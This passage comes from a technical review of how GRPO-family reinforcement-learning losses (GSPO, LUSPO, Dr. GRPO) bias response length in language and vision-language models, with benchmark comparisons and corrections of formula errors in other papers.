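Removing the same factor from GRPO had limited the growth of responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the opposite effect in GSPO to the balance between right and wrong answers in the updates. In GRPO, the two contribute about equally, so they expect the factor to have only a modest effect on overall length. GSPO's limit discards more tokens, and the common setting they used allows larger increases in probability than decreases. More wrong answers then fall outside the limit, so right answers dominate the updates, and the 1/T factor favours short right answers.

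In a controlled comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. This fits the explanation, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the limit from that of GSPO's other changes. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 44.0% with GRPO, 43.6% with GSPO and 45.6% with LUSPO. LUSPO scored lower than GRPO on two of the six, and most of its lead came from one benchmark, LogicVista.

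The shrinkage also depended on the training data. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems, responses grew under GSPO too. GSPO's average accuracy was again 43.6%, while LUSPO's was 45.9%. Shrinking responses therefore probably don't fully explain GSPO's lower accuracy.

LUSPO removes only one of GSPO's two dependences on length. It keeps the exponent in s, which, as *ReSPO* (2026) points out, can give short and long responses the same s even when their total probabilities have changed by very different amounts. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, a 100-token response becomes about 1.1 times as likely and a 1,000-token response about 2.7 times as likely, but s is 1.001 for both.

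### When longer reasoning helps

Liu, Chen and colleagues treat much of the extra length as waste, while Liu, Yin and colleagues treat it as room for better reasoning. Nohara and colleagues varied length more directly by training policies with length penalties of different strengths. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DAPO's rule and no penalty scored 19.5% and wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer. With the best penalty, it scored 24.7% and wrote about 6,600 tokens per answer.

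The best length depended on the model and the test. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5% for the same model and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. On the other benchmarks, the Qwen3-1.7B policy without a penalty did at least as well as the best penalised one.

Where accuracy fell at long lengths, the policy's most common answer to each problem was still right more often, but its individual answers varied more. Extra reasoning can therefore improve the most common answer while making a single attempt less reliable, so average length is a poor guide to whether a loss rule has helped.

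### Conflicting accounts of the bias

Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes about the formulas. Token averaging gives every token in a group the same denominator, while averaging within each response first spreads a response's penalty thinly over its tokens. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reverses this, attributing thinly spread penalties to token averaging and recommending averaging within each response first. *Debate as Reward* (2026) makes a similar reversal. Its formula for Dr. GRPO sums over tokens without dividing by length, so longer responses contribute more, but the paper says that Dr. GRPO makes responses contribute equally and that GRPO gives long outputs larger gradients.

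Samineni and colleagues attribute the length preference to giving every token the same advantage and then scaling it with length. Only the scaling creates the preference, because the gradient of the expected reward also gives every token the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end.

*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training problems lengthen responses because the policy gets more of them wrong, but this doesn't follow from the denominator alone. If two of 16 answers are right, they have advantages of about +2.65 each, and the other 14 have about −0.38 each. Each group's advantages total about 5.3 in magnitude, so GRPO gives the two groups equal total weight. Hard problems could still lengthen responses if longer attempts succeed more often.

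*Cliff* (2026) concludes that GRPO lengthens responses only when right answers are longer than wrong ones. This is compatible with the claim by Liu, Chen and colleagues, which concerns a different quantity. If the chance of success is the same at every length, the average of (R − b) / T is zero at every length, so the loss does not push overall length up or down. But a policy that can tell when it is stuck still gains by writing more in those cases and stopping early when it is likely to be right, so wrong answers can get longer while right ones get shorter.

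These preferences follow from the algebra, but only experiments can show how much they matter compared with everything else that affects length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under ordinary GRPO shrank almost to nothing. Nohara and colleagues reversed the trend in length without changing the denominator. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses got shorter and its accuracy fell when they made many updates from each large batch, but with one update per batch its responses got longer and its accuracy stayed stable.
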